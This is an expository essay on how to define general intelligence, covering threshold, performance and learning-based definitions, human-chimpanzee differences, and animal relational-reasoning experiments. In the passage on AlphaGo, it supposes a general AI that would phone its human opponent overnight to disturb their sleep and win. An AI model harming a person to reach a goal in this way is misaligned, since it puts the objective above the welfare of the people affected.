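# Defining General Intelligence: A Human-Chimpanzee Threshold or Task Performance

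## The question and the terms it needs

General intelligence is, roughly, the ability to learn and solve problems across very many domains. People have a good deal of it, since they learn algebra and driving with brains that evolved before either existed. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system with the same ability. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that the term AGI became popular in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Some researchers felt then that their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess. They wanted a name for the older goal of a broadly capable machine, but they never agreed on what would count as one.

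General intelligence is defined in three competing ways. A threshold definition equates it with the capacity that humans have and chimpanzees lack, which lets people learn science, engineering and other skills that evolution never prepared them for. A performance definition is based on the range of tasks a system can do and how well it does them. A learning-based definition is based on how efficiently a system acquires skills it was not prepared for.

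Suppose an AI system drafts contracts, reads X-rays, writes software and answers graduate-level physics questions about as well as specialists do. Almost all of its ability comes from training, which ended before anyone used it. When it is given a card game with unfamiliar rules, or the filing conventions of a small firm, it does about as badly on the hundredth attempt as on the first, whereas a new employee would catch on within hours. This system has a good claim to be AGI under a performance definition, because it does many things well, but a poor one under a learning-based definition. A threshold definition gives no quick answer. The system can read X-rays, which no chimpanzee can do, but once in use it doesn't show the human ability to pick up new domains, and people can reasonably disagree about whether its training was the relevant kind of learning.

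The question here is not about IQ. People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists attribute this to a common factor called *g*, which describes how people differ from one another. *General intelligence*, an online reference entry that sets out the threshold definition, compares studying *g* to ranking pigeons by how well they fly, when someone trying to invent the aeroplane wants to know how birds stay up at all.

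### Humans and chimpanzees

Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestral population. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) dates the split to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago, and chimpanzees have been evolving since then for just as long as humans have. Any comparison of the two is therefore between two living species, not a species and its ancestor. The intermediate forms on the human side are all extinct.

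Human and chimpanzee genomes, each about three billion letters long, are very similar, though the exact figure depends on which differences one counts. Varki and Altheide, in *Comparing the human and chimpanzee genomes*, put the number of single-letter differences at about 35 million, a little over 1 percent of the total. Insertions and deletions affect roughly another 90 million letters, or 3 percent. Together these come to about 4 percent, consistent with the 96 percent identity reported in NHGRI's *New Genome Comparison Finds Chimps, Humans Very Similar at the DNA Level* (2005), the US genome institute's announcement of the first comprehensive comparison.

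Newer sequences include repetitive stretches that earlier work left out and that are harder to compare. Yoo and colleagues found that between 12.5 and 27.3 percent of an ape genome could not be aligned one-to-one with another. That range covers several ape species and partly reflects the difficulty of aligning repetitive DNA, so it should not replace the 4 percent figure. The percentage of DNA letters that differ is a poor guide to how much minds differ. Yoo and colleagues also list a few genes that only humans have and that researchers associate with the evolution of the frontal cortex. A change of that sort could affect the mind far more than millions of altered letters elsewhere.

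Brain size is the most obvious physical difference between humans and chimpanzees. In *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023) give the average volume inside the skull, which closely tracks brain size, as 405 millilitres in chimpanzees and 1,330 in living people, about 3.3 times as much. The extra volume seems to have come well after the two lines split. *Ardipithecus ramidus*, a probable early member of the human line that lived in eastern Africa about 4.4 million years ago, had a skull volume of only 300 to 350 millilitres, judging by the one reasonably complete individual. Volume is a crude measure because it leaves out how many neurons the brain contains.

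### Degree and kind

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin addressed the objection that humans differ too much mentally from other animals to have descended from one. He granted that the difference was enormous, and imagined an ape admitting that it could crack nuts with a stone but that the thought of shaping the stone into a tool was beyond it. But he held that the difference was "certainly one of degree and not of kind", because memory, attention, curiosity, imitation and reason all appear in other animals, sometimes in a rudimentary form and sometimes well developed. He added that the mental gap between a lamprey and an ape is wider than the gap between an ape and a human, and that countless intermediate species fill the wider gap.

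Darwin did not say exactly what would count as a difference in kind. The psychologist Euan Macphail did in a 1985 paper on vertebrate intelligence, which Colombo and Scarf (2020) quote in *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?* By his definition, two species differ qualitatively, or in kind, when one has a mechanism that is "absent in another". They differ quantitatively, or in degree, when both have the mechanism but one uses it more efficiently.

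This makes the distinction a matter of mechanisms, which experimenters must infer from behaviour, and behaviour can mislead in either direction. In one task, for example, an animal sees a sample image and must then pick the matching one from a pair. An animal that understands "same" should still succeed when the images are completely new. Chimpanzees and monkeys do, but pigeons in early studies mostly did not, which could be taken as evidence that they lacked the concept.

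In a 1997 experiment, Anthony Wright varied how often pigeons had to peck the sample before the choices appeared. Birds that pecked it ten or twenty times succeeded with new images, while those that pecked it once or not at all failed. Colombo's own group later found that even twenty pecks were not enough for birds trained on two images, but birds trained on three did very well. Two images produce only four possible displays, which a pigeon can memorise, while three produce twelve, which makes a general rule easier than memorising. Colombo and Scarf report that with both adjustments the pigeons' results were indistinguishable from the monkeys', which means the earlier failures came from a badly chosen test rather than a missing mechanism.

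Success on a task can also mislead. Suppose a researcher rewards an animal for choosing A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E, and then offers it B and D, a pair it has never seen. Young children, chimpanzees, monkeys, rats and pigeons choose B. They may be reasoning about an ordered list, but an animal without a mental list could also succeed if it treated the new pair as B and C, as C and D, or as something unfamiliar, each a third of the time. If it treats the pair as B and C, it chooses B from habit. If it treats the pair as C and D, it avoids D and so chooses B. If the pair seems unfamiliar, it guesses and is right half the time. Its expected score is 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/6, or about 83 percent, which is close to what many animals achieve. Other researchers have challenged associative explanations of this kind, but the arithmetic shows that two species can earn the same score by different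 means.

Macphail's definition also leaves some room for argument about what counts as one mechanism. Suppose a species can hold more items in mind at once than its relatives, and can therefore do a kind of reasoning that they cannot do at all. One psychologist may call this a larger memory, and another may call it a new faculty. The size of the gap between two species doesn't settle whether they differ in mechanism. An immense gap could still be a matter of degree, as Darwin thought the one between humans and apes was, and an extra mechanism could in principle make very little practical difference.

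### Three questions

Arguments about humans, chimpanzees and AGI often conflate three questions: whether human minds differ from those of other primates in kind or only in degree, what produced the difference, and whether it should define general intelligence.

People who attribute human intelligence largely to language can still disagree about whether it differs from animal intelligence in degree or in kind. In *Vertebrate Intelligence* (1985), the paper containing the definition above, Macphail argued that no differences in intelligence, qualitative or quantitative, had been shown among non-human vertebrates. He thought that human superiority might be due solely to a "language-acquisition device", an inborn mechanism for learning language that only our species has. By his definition, that is a difference in kind. Darwin suggested that if abstraction and self-consciousness are peculiar to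 humans, they may be by-products of other advanced faculties, which in turn may result mainly from long use of a highly developed language. But he maintained that the difference was one of degree.

In the lecture slides *why are we so odd?!*, the cognitive scientist Derek Penn agrees with Macphail that human and ape minds differ in kind, but disagrees about the cause. Penn attributes the difference to the ability to reason about relations between relations, as when someone understands an analogy by seeing that two pairs of unlike things are related in the same way. He argues that language alone cannot explain the difference, because chimpanzees trained to use symbols are no better than other chimpanzees at tasks involving tools or causes, and people who lose their language through brain damage keep distinctively human minds. Many of his colleagues reject the premise that the difference is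 one of kind. Penn quotes the primatologist Frans de Waal as not believing in any mental gap between humans and apes.

*Artificial General Intelligence*, a short online entry by Eliezer Yudkowsky from 2017, defines AGI as a machine with some form of the more widely applicable intelligence that distinguishes humans from chimpanzees. This doesn't commit Yudkowsky to a view of what the difference consists of. *General intelligence* explicitly leaves open whether the gap comes from new mental procedures, improvements to old ones, bigger brains, other resources, or some mixture. A person could accept the threshold definition and still agree with Darwin that human and animal minds differ in degree rather than in kind.

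Someone can also consistently believe in a difference in kind and leave it out of the definition. They might fully accept Penn's argument about apes and still judge AI systems by the work they do, as an employer choosing between two systems would. In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and other researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a performance definition that considers what a system can do and sets aside how it does it. Morris told Scientific American that how a system works remains scientifically important.

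The separation is not perfect. Colombo and Scarf cite an old complaint by the neuroscientist Horace Barlow that nobody can say whether species differ quantitatively in intelligence until an agreed definition supplies a scale. Taken strictly, this means the definition must come first. Colombo and Scarf avoid the problem by comparing narrower abilities that experimenters can measure, such as matching or remembering an order. The same approach works for humans and chimpanzees, so researchers can gather evidence on the gap before anyone has settled what "intelligence" means.

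### What a definition is for

Whether the gap should define the term depends partly on what people want from a definition, and they want at least four different things.

One kind of definition names something that needs explaining. It can be quite loose, as long as people can tell what it refers to, but it should not assume the explanation in advance. *General intelligence* defends the threshold definition on these grounds. It aims to explain the range of human achievement in fields where instinct is no help, and defining the term by a particular theory of how the brain makes this possible would prejudge the inquiry.

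An engineer who wants to measure whether this year's system is more general than last year's needs a scale, and usually a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The threshold definition does not provide a scale. The If Anyone Builds It article *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, concedes that no mature formal theory of generality exists. Performance definitions come closer to providing a scale but are still incomplete. The DeepMind proposal grades systems on six levels, from "No AI" to "Superhuman", but as Scientific American points out, it does not specify which tasks to use or how many of them separate a general system from a narrow one.

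Forecasters need an event that observers will recognise when it happens, so a definition by degrees is awkward for them, even if it is sensible on other grounds. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in a 2024 interview that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, and that he and his interviewer would probably not even agree on the year. If he is right, two people whose AGI forecasts are ten years apart may expect the same machines on the same dates.

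Laws and contracts are the most demanding use of a definition of AGI, because each party can gain by interpreting it in its own favour and an outsider has to be able to decide between them. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that a regulation to fit every definition of AGI is "simply impossible", and that the choice of definition could affect which systems a law covers and who is responsible for what they do. Suppose a company licenses the expert system described earlier under a contract that ends when the system qualifies as AGI. The licence may already have ended under a performance definition, but the same system could stay licensed for years under a learning-based one.

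## Defining general intelligence by what separates humans from chimpanzees

The fullest statement of the threshold definition, *General intelligence*, first appeared on Arbital, a website meant to succeed Wikipedia. Contributors wrote much of Arbital's material between about 2015 and 2017, according to *Eliezer’s Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*. The project ended in 2017, and the online forum LessWrong took over its public pages in early 2025. The forum's announcement, *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, includes the entry in a selection of Eliezer Yudkowsky's best writing for the site, so the argument is almost certainly his, although other people can edit the page. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the same idea on the If Anyone Builds It website, the online supplement to their 2025 book.

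### From many domains to one capacity

Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct. Humans have neither instinct, but a person can look at both structures and imagine a gigantic dam with a honeycomb inside it. Yudkowsky and Soares give a similar example on If Anyone Builds It. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour, and a sperm whale can dive miles below the surface, but neither could survive in the other's habitat. Humans have flown faster than the falcon and dived deeper than the whale in metal vehicles they designed, although their ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear.

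*General intelligence* starts from the observation that humans outdo chimpanzees in many domains at once, from shipbuilding to algebra. Natural selection cannot have prepared humans for each domain separately, because our distant ancestors did not need algebra to survive. If the domains had nothing in common, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for one species to lead in all of them. Yudkowsky concludes that the domains share some underlying mental work, which humans do better than chimpanzees.

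To show how skills that look different can depend on the same abilities, Yudkowsky imagines an ancient Greek who knows nothing about the brain. Sailing a ship, working metal and fighting with a spear seem unrelated to this Greek. Someone who has heard of the cerebral cortex and the cerebellum can see that all three require plans made up of smaller plans, and movements that the body corrects along the way. A brain that was better at planning and at correcting movement would improve all three skills. Yudkowsky describes the example as hugely oversimplified.

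The argument is strong evidence that humans have at least one advantage that carries over between domains, but much weaker evidence about what that advantage is. Suppose humans differed from chimpanzees only in how well they learn from one another. A person could learn metalwork from a smith and navigation from a sailor, even if the two skills had nothing in common except that both can be taught. The record of human achievement would look the same, but people would rely on the same ability across domains only when learning skills, not when using them.

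These achievements may also belong to groups rather than individuals, since nobody builds a submarine alone. *Disjunctive AI scenarios*, an online discussion, includes the claim that an isolated human is hardly more capable than a chimpanzee. A commenter points out in reply that humans can learn language, and that no chimpanzee has been recorded doing so. This shifts the comparison from what a lone adult can make to what an individual can learn, which is the right comparison for a definition about learning.

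Yudkowsky thinks that people underestimate how much domains have in common. The differences between a ship and a sword are obvious, but the mental work they share stays hidden until somebody discovers it. Neuroscience has already revealed some of this work and will probably reveal more, so Yudkowsky argues that people should raise their estimates of the overlap now. The history of AI gives some reason to lower those estimates. Yudkowsky acknowledges that, contrary to some serious predictions, engineers built programs that play Go better than any human without first building a general AI.

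How much two domains overlap affects how easily an AI could be built to be good at one and not the other. Someone who has learned to drive blue cars can drive red ones without further practice, and making a driver who could handle only blue cars would take deliberate effort. But learning tic-tac-toe doesn't help with recognising pictures of cats. Some researchers hope for an AI that is superb at engineering but a poor judge of human psychology. Whether that is possible depends on how much those two domains overlap. Humans are better than chimpanzees at both, but that doesn't settle whether the two abilities would go together in a machine with a different design.

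### A phenomenon without a mechanism

The threshold definition leaves the cause of human generality open, just as people could identify water before they knew it was made of hydrogen and oxygen. Yudkowsky also offers a more specific account in *General intelligence*, which he warns depends more on theory. He describes general intelligence as the ability to model many domains and make plans that span them. AlphaGo, the program that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol, searched only among legal moves for ones that led to a winning board. A general AI with the same aim might learn that its opponent was human, that humans play worse when they are tired, and that a ringing telephone wakes them up. It could then improve its chances by phoning its opponent during the night before the match. Each step of this plan draws on a different domain, and the plan would fail if the AI lacked knowledge of any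 one of them.

In If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares compare two people who have just moved to a new town. Alice memorises the turns from her house to the hardware store, then separately memorises the routes to the grocery store and her office. Beth studies a map. Alice may well be faster on her usual routes, but Beth can drive anywhere, avoid rush-hour traffic, and perhaps design a street layout for another town. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the way to assess generality is by how much something learns, not how much it knows.

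If an examiner tested both women only on the routes Alice had memorised, Alice would score higher. The result would accurately measure their performance on those routes but would be a misleading guide to what either of them could do next. In this respect, the threshold definition is closer to the learning-based definitions than to the performance definitions. It differs from the learning-based ones mainly because it uses a comparison with chimpanzees instead of a measured rate of learning.

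### Why IQ and human-level ability are different things

The psychologist Charles Spearman discovered the common factor *g* by comparing scores on different tests. Students' French scores had a correlation of 0.67 with their English scores and 0.88 with a central score constructed from all the tests. A central score can predict French scores better because each result reflects both a common factor and influences specific to the subject, and these specific influences tend to cancel out when many subjects are combined. *General intelligence* mistakenly equates a correlation of 0.67 with predicting 67 percent of the variation. The correct share is the square of the correlation, or about 45 percent for English and 77 percent for the central score.

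Because these figures come from differences between students, they don't measure what all the students have in common. No child could take the tests without the ability to learn a language, but almost every child has it, so it contributes very little to the spread of scores. A capacity that all humans had to exactly the same extent would not show up in *g* at all, even if it were the entire difference between humans and chimpanzees.

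Yudkowsky treats *g* as weak evidence for general intelligence, reasoning that IQ would probably not exist without it. Yudkowsky sees it as much stronger evidence that the same species can land probes on Mars and prove Fermat's Last Theorem. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* presents a more sceptical view, in which *g* shows only that various human abilities are correlated, and humans could have correlated abilities and still be hopeless in many domains.

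Researchers who study animals often use the term differently. According to *Evolution of general intelligence*, recent studies are consistent with general intelligence in rodents and non-human primates, although researchers still need to validate the interpretation of a *g* factor as general intelligence. These findings don't conflict with the threshold definition, which reserves the term for what chimpanzees lack, because the two uses of the term refer to different properties.

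A threshold definition also treats differences among humans as small. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) describes Yudkowsky's view that people wrongly imagine the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee as about equal to the gap between an ordinary person and Einstein. He considers the second gap trivial by comparison, whether measured by evolutionary work, number of neurons, brain structure or task performance. *The range of human intelligence*, a page from the AI Impacts research project on the future of AI, instead describes the human range of performance as large relative to the space below it on tasks people care about, despite how similar human brains are.

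Chess helps to reconcile these views. A grandmaster and a beginner have very similar brains, and the beginner can learn the rules as well as the grandmaster can. But the beginner will lose every game to the grandmaster, and so will win no more games than a chimpanzee, which can't play at all. Someone who defines intelligence by performance therefore has good reason to care about differences that the threshold definition ignores.

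In *General intelligence*, Yudkowsky advises against equating general intelligence in the threshold sense with human-level ability, even though humans are the only known example of it. Humans evolved by small steps from earlier primates, and they have special abilities for walking, throwing stones and outwitting one another in addition to whatever generality requires. An artificial mind might have the generality without these abilities. It could be weaker than a human mind and still be much more general than a chimpanzee's, and it would not resemble a human with a disability. A machine might also be more general than people. For example, if it could rewrite its own code, it might give itself a special talent for programming, whereas human programmers have to rely on brain areas that evolved for seeing and hearing.

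Yudkowsky and Soares accept the phrase "human-level intelligence" more readily in *Is “human-level intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, another page of the online supplement. They use it for whatever allows humans, and not chimpanzees, to build and maintain a technological civilisation. This standard is more demanding than the Arbital entry's definition of general intelligence. A weak general mind might learn many unfamiliar subjects, slowly and badly, without ever getting as far as smelting iron. It would meet the Arbital definition but fall short of human-level intelligence as the supplement describes it.

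### Degrees, thresholds and switches

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that generality comes in degrees, and If Anyone Builds It illustrates this with game-playing programs. The chess computer Deep Blue could not play other board games, even checkers. A variant of the algorithm behind AlphaGo set new records in chess and also excelled at Atari video games. It still could not fetch milk from a store, but it was more general than Deep Blue.

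*Is “human-level intelligence” a meaningful concept?* also argues that humans crossed a threshold at some point after their line split from that of chimpanzees. Chimpanzees don't write or do any science, even badly, and no one has found evidence that *Homo erectus*, an extinct human relative, made even failed attempts to build nuclear reactors two million years ago. Intelligence can come in degrees and still have a threshold, because a gradual change in the brain could have caused an abrupt change in what people achieved, much as gradually adding uranium can start a chain reaction.

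Thane Ruthenis takes a stricter position in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), a LessWrong essay. Ruthenis thinks a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, "with nothing in-between", and argues for this mainly by analogy with a concept from computer science.

A system is Turing-complete if it could carry out any calculation that any computer can, given enough time and memory. The term comes from the mathematician Alan Turing, who described an imaginary machine with this ability. A machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory is not Turing-complete. It cannot check whether the brackets match in formulas of every length, because a long enough run of opening brackets will exceed the number it can track. With suitable instructions and an unlimited strip of paper to write on and read back, the same machine could check the brackets, play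 chess or imitate any other computer. Turing-completeness has no degrees, although Turing-complete machines may differ enormously in speed.

Ruthenis argues that human thought is universal in the same way. People can think about any mathematical object. When a problem has too many parts to hold in mind, they group the parts into larger units that follow their own rules, as when an economist treats a mass of traders as a market. If everything in the world has a mathematical description, then humans can in principle understand everything. They may run out of memory, but pen and paper can help, and Ruthenis regards this limit as merely quantitative.

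Ruthenis also thinks that any general mind would have to work this way. The world is larger than any mind within it, so a mind has to simplify, and it cannot know in advance what kind of simplification the next subject will need. The concepts that work in particle physics are no use in geopolitics, so only a mind that can handle arbitrary new concepts will cope with both. Ruthenis sees a precedent in probability theory, where a few simple requirements for sound reasoning determine the rules.

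No brain or physical computer is strictly Turing-complete, because each has finite memory. Ruthenis handles this by ignoring memory limits, but if they don't count for humans, they shouldn't count for chimpanzees either. The difference between the two species might be such a limit.

A commenter on Ruthenis's essay points out that Turing-completeness is also very easy to achieve. Rule 110, for example, is Turing-complete even though it only updates a row of black and white cells, setting each cell's next colour from its present colour and those of its two neighbours. If the threshold for minds is similarly easy to pass, many animals may have passed it long before humans existed, and so may the artificial neural networks of 1995. The differences that matter would then come from what a mind gains afterwards, such as more memory, better methods and more knowledge.

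Ruthenis replies that general intelligence is a way of planning that can immediately use any new concept the mind constructs, which is more than Turing-completeness. A person who has forgotten everything about tic-tac-toe, hears the rules again, and has an hour to think will easily beat a machine that moves at random. They can work out from the rules alone that the centre square is a good choice, without playing any practice games, even in their head. An animal that finds a new fruit, by contrast, has to taste it to learn whether it is good.

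This reply makes the theory more plausible as an account of human thinking, but it weakens the case for a binary property. Ruthenis says that the planning ability is all-or-nothing because it requires Turing-completeness, which is all-or-nothing. An ability can come in degrees even if it requires something all-or-nothing. A person either has access to a piano or doesn't, but there are many levels of skill at playing one. Ruthenis would need a separate argument that no mind can be partly able to plan with new concepts.

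The commenter adds that programmers combined planning with general-purpose computing decades ago, and that giving programs complete freedom in the models they can use has not made them correspondingly better, as far as the commenter knows. On the fruit example, the commenter says that nobody can explain rules to an animal without language. The commenter thinks that animals form abstract ideas too, and that language and culture are enough to explain why humans have done so much more with theirs. Ruthenis answers that a species couldn't have language and culture without the general planning ability. Neither has evidence to settle this point, and Ruthenis suggests that further progress would require mathematical models and experiments.

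Ruthenis and the commenter also disagree about what the world would look like if general intelligence were not binary. Ruthenis would expect some things to baffle humans permanently. Octopuses, for example, might often benefit from behavior that no human could ever explain. In fact, people seem able to understand whatever animals do. The commenter replies that animals and the universe once baffled humans too, and became less baffling as people pooled their observations over generations. Ruthenis's evidence is also weaker than it looks, because scientists would list something humans could never understand as an unsolved problem, and it would be hard to distinguish from problems they had not solved yet.

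Another commenter accepts that universality is binary but doubts that reaching it would bring a jump in capability. In their view, a system's learned methods gradually become more complex and more widely applicable, and the system becomes universal when those methods pass a certain point. A system just past that point would be only slightly more capable than one just before it. In 2023, the commenter thought existing language models might already be universal.

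Ruthenis expects a larger change because a universal system could improve its own understanding without constant outside feedback, using each new concept to build the next. The commenter agrees that this would create a feedback loop but notes that others already exist, since better AI helps researchers build better AI. It isn't clear why the new loop should be much more powerful than the old ones. Ruthenis points to protein folding, where AI systems outperform the best methods humans had devised by hand. This suggests that existing data can contain discoveries people have missed, but because the protein-folding systems are narrow, it doesn't show that only a universal system could find them.

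Ruthenis also allows for a delay between acquiring general intelligence and showing it. Humans lived as hunter-gatherers for thousands of years after their brains reached modern size. Similarly, an AI's general component might at first be weak, rarely used, or overridden by more specialised parts. This makes the theory easier to reconcile with gradual progress, but observers might then see nothing unusual when the supposed switch occurred.

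A sharp threshold doesn't require a switch. Another commenter suggests a comparison with a series of numbers in which each term is a fixed fraction of the one before. If the first term is 1, the terms add up to 2 when the fraction is 0.5, 5 when it is 0.8, and 10 when it is 0.9. Once the fraction reaches 1, the total grows without limit. The fraction can rise smoothly to 1, and no new ingredient enters when it gets there. This fits what Yudkowsky and Soares say about humans better than the analogy with Turing-completeness does, since it allows for both degrees and a threshold.

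The two versions also differ on whether a machine could be more general than humans. Yudkowsky says it could, and gives the example of an AI that rewrites its own code to become an excellent programmer. Ruthenis thinks humans already have the complete algorithm for general intelligence but lack the power to rewrite some parts of their own minds. If a second AI watched Yudkowsky's AI and deleted its programming talent every time it developed, the combined system could do less than the first AI alone, although nothing would be wrong with the first AI's general intelligence. Ruthenis considers the disagreement with Yudkowsky largely verbal. The wording still matters for a definition, because it determines whether "more general than a human" describes something possible or is a misuse of the term.

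### Objections to the definition

Since the definition takes humans as its only example, it can't show which human features general intelligence requires and which merely accompany it in humans. These features include language, skilled hands, long childhoods and large societies. A defender can reply that biologists face the same problem with life, since all known organisms appear to share a common ancestor, and have still learned a great deal by studying them. But biologists have trouble saying what would count as life on another planet, and the threshold definition makes it similarly hard to say whether an unfamiliar kind of machine is generally intelligent.

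Critics also object to using humans as the standard. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes a common assumption that all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, on a single scale, with humans as an important benchmark and the textbook example of general intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares recognise the problem in *Is “human-level intelligence” a meaningful concept?*. They imagine aliens with technology about as advanced as ours who are better than humans at chess but worse at abstract mathematics, or who think more slowly but remember more. Asking whether these aliens were human-level would be as reasonable as asking whether humans were "alien-level".

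They ignore the detailed profile of human abilities and ask what makes a technological civilisation possible. This test would put the aliens on the human side of the threshold, but it doesn't remove all of the bias. An underwater species might learn as well as humans do and still never smelt iron, because it could not light a fire. Yudkowsky's original wording, which concerns the variety of domains a mind can learn, handles this case better.

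The definition also provides no test for a single system. It identifies humans by the record of a whole species over many thousands of years, and a new AI model has no such record. Yudkowsky and Soares advise looking at how much a system learns, but that would require a measure of generality, which they lack.

Ruthenis explains why an improvised test may not show whether a model is general. If someone tells a language model that the made-up word "vulpnftj" stands for −1 and asks for the sum of 3 and vulpnftj, the model answers 2, using a fact it had never seen before. Ruthenis believes the model has only filled in a blank in a procedure it learned in training, and that a model with enough such procedures would be very hard to distinguish from a general one. Even an invented game might be a blend of two games the model already knew. Similarly, the Alice in the earlier example would pass any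 driving test in town if she had memorised every route there.

The obvious remedy is to test the system on tasks far from anything it has practised, but Ruthenis doubts that anyone can measure that distance. Ruthenis would consider founding a new science decisive, but most humans would fail that test too. Anyone deciding whether a particular system is AGI will therefore need another definition, or at least a test to go with this one.

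A further objection is that abilities form a continuum with no natural place to draw a line. Yudkowsky considers a version of this in *General intelligence*, using the example of a hash function. A hash function turns text into a short code, and if the function is secure, recovering the text from the code is practically impossible. Suppose someone chooses a long random string, computes its code, and writes a tiny program that stores the original string. The program can output the string that produced the code, but a superintelligence without access to the program or its author could not. So no physically possible mind can solve every problem. Some people might conclude that there is only a continuum of minds that solve more and more problems, and that it is unremarkable that humans learn far more domains than chimpanzees do.

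Yudkowsky calls this a continuum fallacy, the mistake of denying a difference because there are cases in between. Day fades gradually into night, but noon and midnight are still different. His reply works well against anyone who denies that there is a remarkable gap between humans and chimpanzees, but it doesn't help someone who accepts the gap and wants to know where general intelligence begins.

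The question of where to draw the line between chimpanzees and humans hardly arises among living species, because the intermediate forms on the human side are extinct. It may well arise for AI, since developers can build systems at many points between the two. The threshold definition would clearly classify systems that plainly learned as widely as humans or only as widely as chimpanzees. For systems in the middle, people would have to choose a cut-off by convention, and they might reasonably choose different ones for a scientific study and for a contract.

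## What humans and other primates do on the same tests

In *Darwin's mistake* (2008), Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli argue fully for Penn's view that only humans reason systematically about relations between relations. They accept that many animals perceive relations. A baboon can tell whether two pictures match, and a scrub-jay keeps track of which rival watched it hide food in which tray, but neither task requires comparing one relation with another. A preschool child makes that kind of comparison when she understands that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, because the nest and the doghouse look nothing alike and share only their role as a home.

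Roles are central to the hypothesis. Swapping the names in "John loves Mary" changes the meaning, so anyone who understands the sentence must keep track of who loves whom. Sameness is a much less demanding relation, because two identical pictures can be swapped without changing anything. Penn and colleagues think that a single ability to handle roles is necessary, though not sufficient, for the full human forms of language, logic, explanation by hidden causes and the understanding of other minds.

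In a commentary published with the article, Tetzlaff and Carruthers object that these skills have too little in common. Working out what somebody believes, or what makes an apple fall, means finding a hidden cause, and they don't think that requires reasoning about relations between relations. They think humans have several learning mechanisms that other animals lack, which would still be a difference in kind.

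### Matching one pair to another

The usual test of relational reasoning in animals is relational match-to-sample, which the psychologist David Premack introduced in 1983. An animal sees a sample pair and chooses between two other pairs. If the sample is AA, it should choose BB over CD. If the sample is EF, it should choose GH over JJ. The correct pair never contains an item from the sample, so looking for a familiar picture doesn't help. Many researchers have treated success as a simple form of analogy.

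Penn and colleagues think an animal could succeed by judging how varied the sample is and picking whichever display is about equally varied. Neither of these simple steps involves representing "same" or "different" as a relation.

Researchers measure variety with entropy, a quantity from information theory. Hochmann, Tuerk and colleagues (2017), in *Children’s representation of abstract relations in relational/array match-to-sample tasks*, give a formula for a display of N pictures, of which s are identical and d are each unlike all the others:

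H = −(d/N) log₂(1/N) − (s/N) log₂(s/N)

Sixteen identical pictures have an entropy of 0, and sixteen different ones have an entropy of 4. With two pictures, the values are 0 and 1. An animal that judges displays by their variety should therefore find large ones easy and small ones hard, even though the meanings of "same" and "different" don't depend on the number of pictures.

Fagot, Wasserman and Young, in *Discriminating the relation between relations* (2001), tested this with two baboons and two people. Both baboons learned to match displays of 16 pictures, and could do so even when the samples contained pictures they had never seen. When the experimenters reduced the sample from 16 pictures to 2, the people's performance barely changed. The baboons did as well as before when the two pictures were the same, but fell to chance when they were different. The shortcut predicts this result,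 because two identical pictures still have an entropy of 0, while the entropy of a varied sample drops from 4 to 1, which is hard to tell from 0.

Results from mixed displays support the same conclusion. A display of thirteen identical pictures and three odd ones has an entropy of about 1, and baboons have trouble distinguishing it from sixteen identical pictures. A companion study, *Same-Different Conceptualization by Baboons (Papio papio)* by Wasserman, Fagot and Young, found that entropy described baboons' choices better than several rival measures. Blurring the icons and shifting them out of line suggested that the animals were not simply responding to a tidy layout. By contrast, about 80 percent of human adults who receive the same training treat any display with an odd picture as "different".

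Penn and colleagues see a difference in kind here. Fagot and colleagues were more cautious about their own results, concluding that baboons can discriminate relations between relations, that entropy may underlie the concepts of same and different, and that additional processes may be at work in humans. With two baboons and two people, the experiment is good evidence of what those baboons were doing but little evidence of what baboons could learn to do.

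Humans are also less reliable on these tasks than the contrast with other primates suggests. Hochmann and colleagues found that three- and four-year-olds generally fail relational matching with two-item displays, and that children don't succeed robustly until they are six. Three-year-olds can match 16-item displays, but apparently by comparing how varied the items are (their entropy), as baboons do. Some four-year-olds succeed with pairs and explain their choices with words for "same" and "different". In another experiment they describe, adults had to work out, from feedback alone, a rule that separated identical pairs from different ones. After 48 trials, 52 percent had not learned it. These adults obviously knew what "same" meant, but had not worked out that the rule depended on it.

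### Symbols, apes and crows

Premack's chimpanzee Sarah, who had learned tokens meaning "same" and "different", passed the relational matching test, while chimpanzees without such training failed. In 1997 Roger Thompson and colleagues tested five chimpanzees. Four had earlier experience with symbols, either for same and different or for numbers, and only those four passed.

Thompson and Timothy Flemming, in another commentary on the 2008 article, suggest that symbols make a hard problem easy, because a chimpanzee that mentally labels both AA and BB as "same" only has to match the two labels. Symbols seem to help children in a similar way. Cantlon and Piantadosi write in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024) that children under four pass relational tasks only when someone gives them a word for the relation. The psychologists Dedre Gentner and Stella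 Christie therefore give language and other symbols a much larger role in human relational reasoning than Penn and colleagues do.

Thompson and Flemming also challenge the shortcut. Rhesus monkeys can learn to pick one colour for an identical pair and another for a non-identical pair, so they can evidently tell the two apart. If relational matching required only that ability, they should pass it too, but they failed over thousands of trials. Flemming's monkeys also learned to sort six-item displays and, unlike the baboons, did not get worse when the displays shrank to two items.

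Penn and colleagues reply that a difference in entropy between 0 and 1 is small but still usable, and that practice with symbols may teach apes to attend to it. They add that relational matching may involve more computation than sorting, and that species may differ in how well they detect variety. These explanations are possible, but they make the theory harder to test, because the shortcut can now explain an animal's success and insensitivity to variety can explain its failure.

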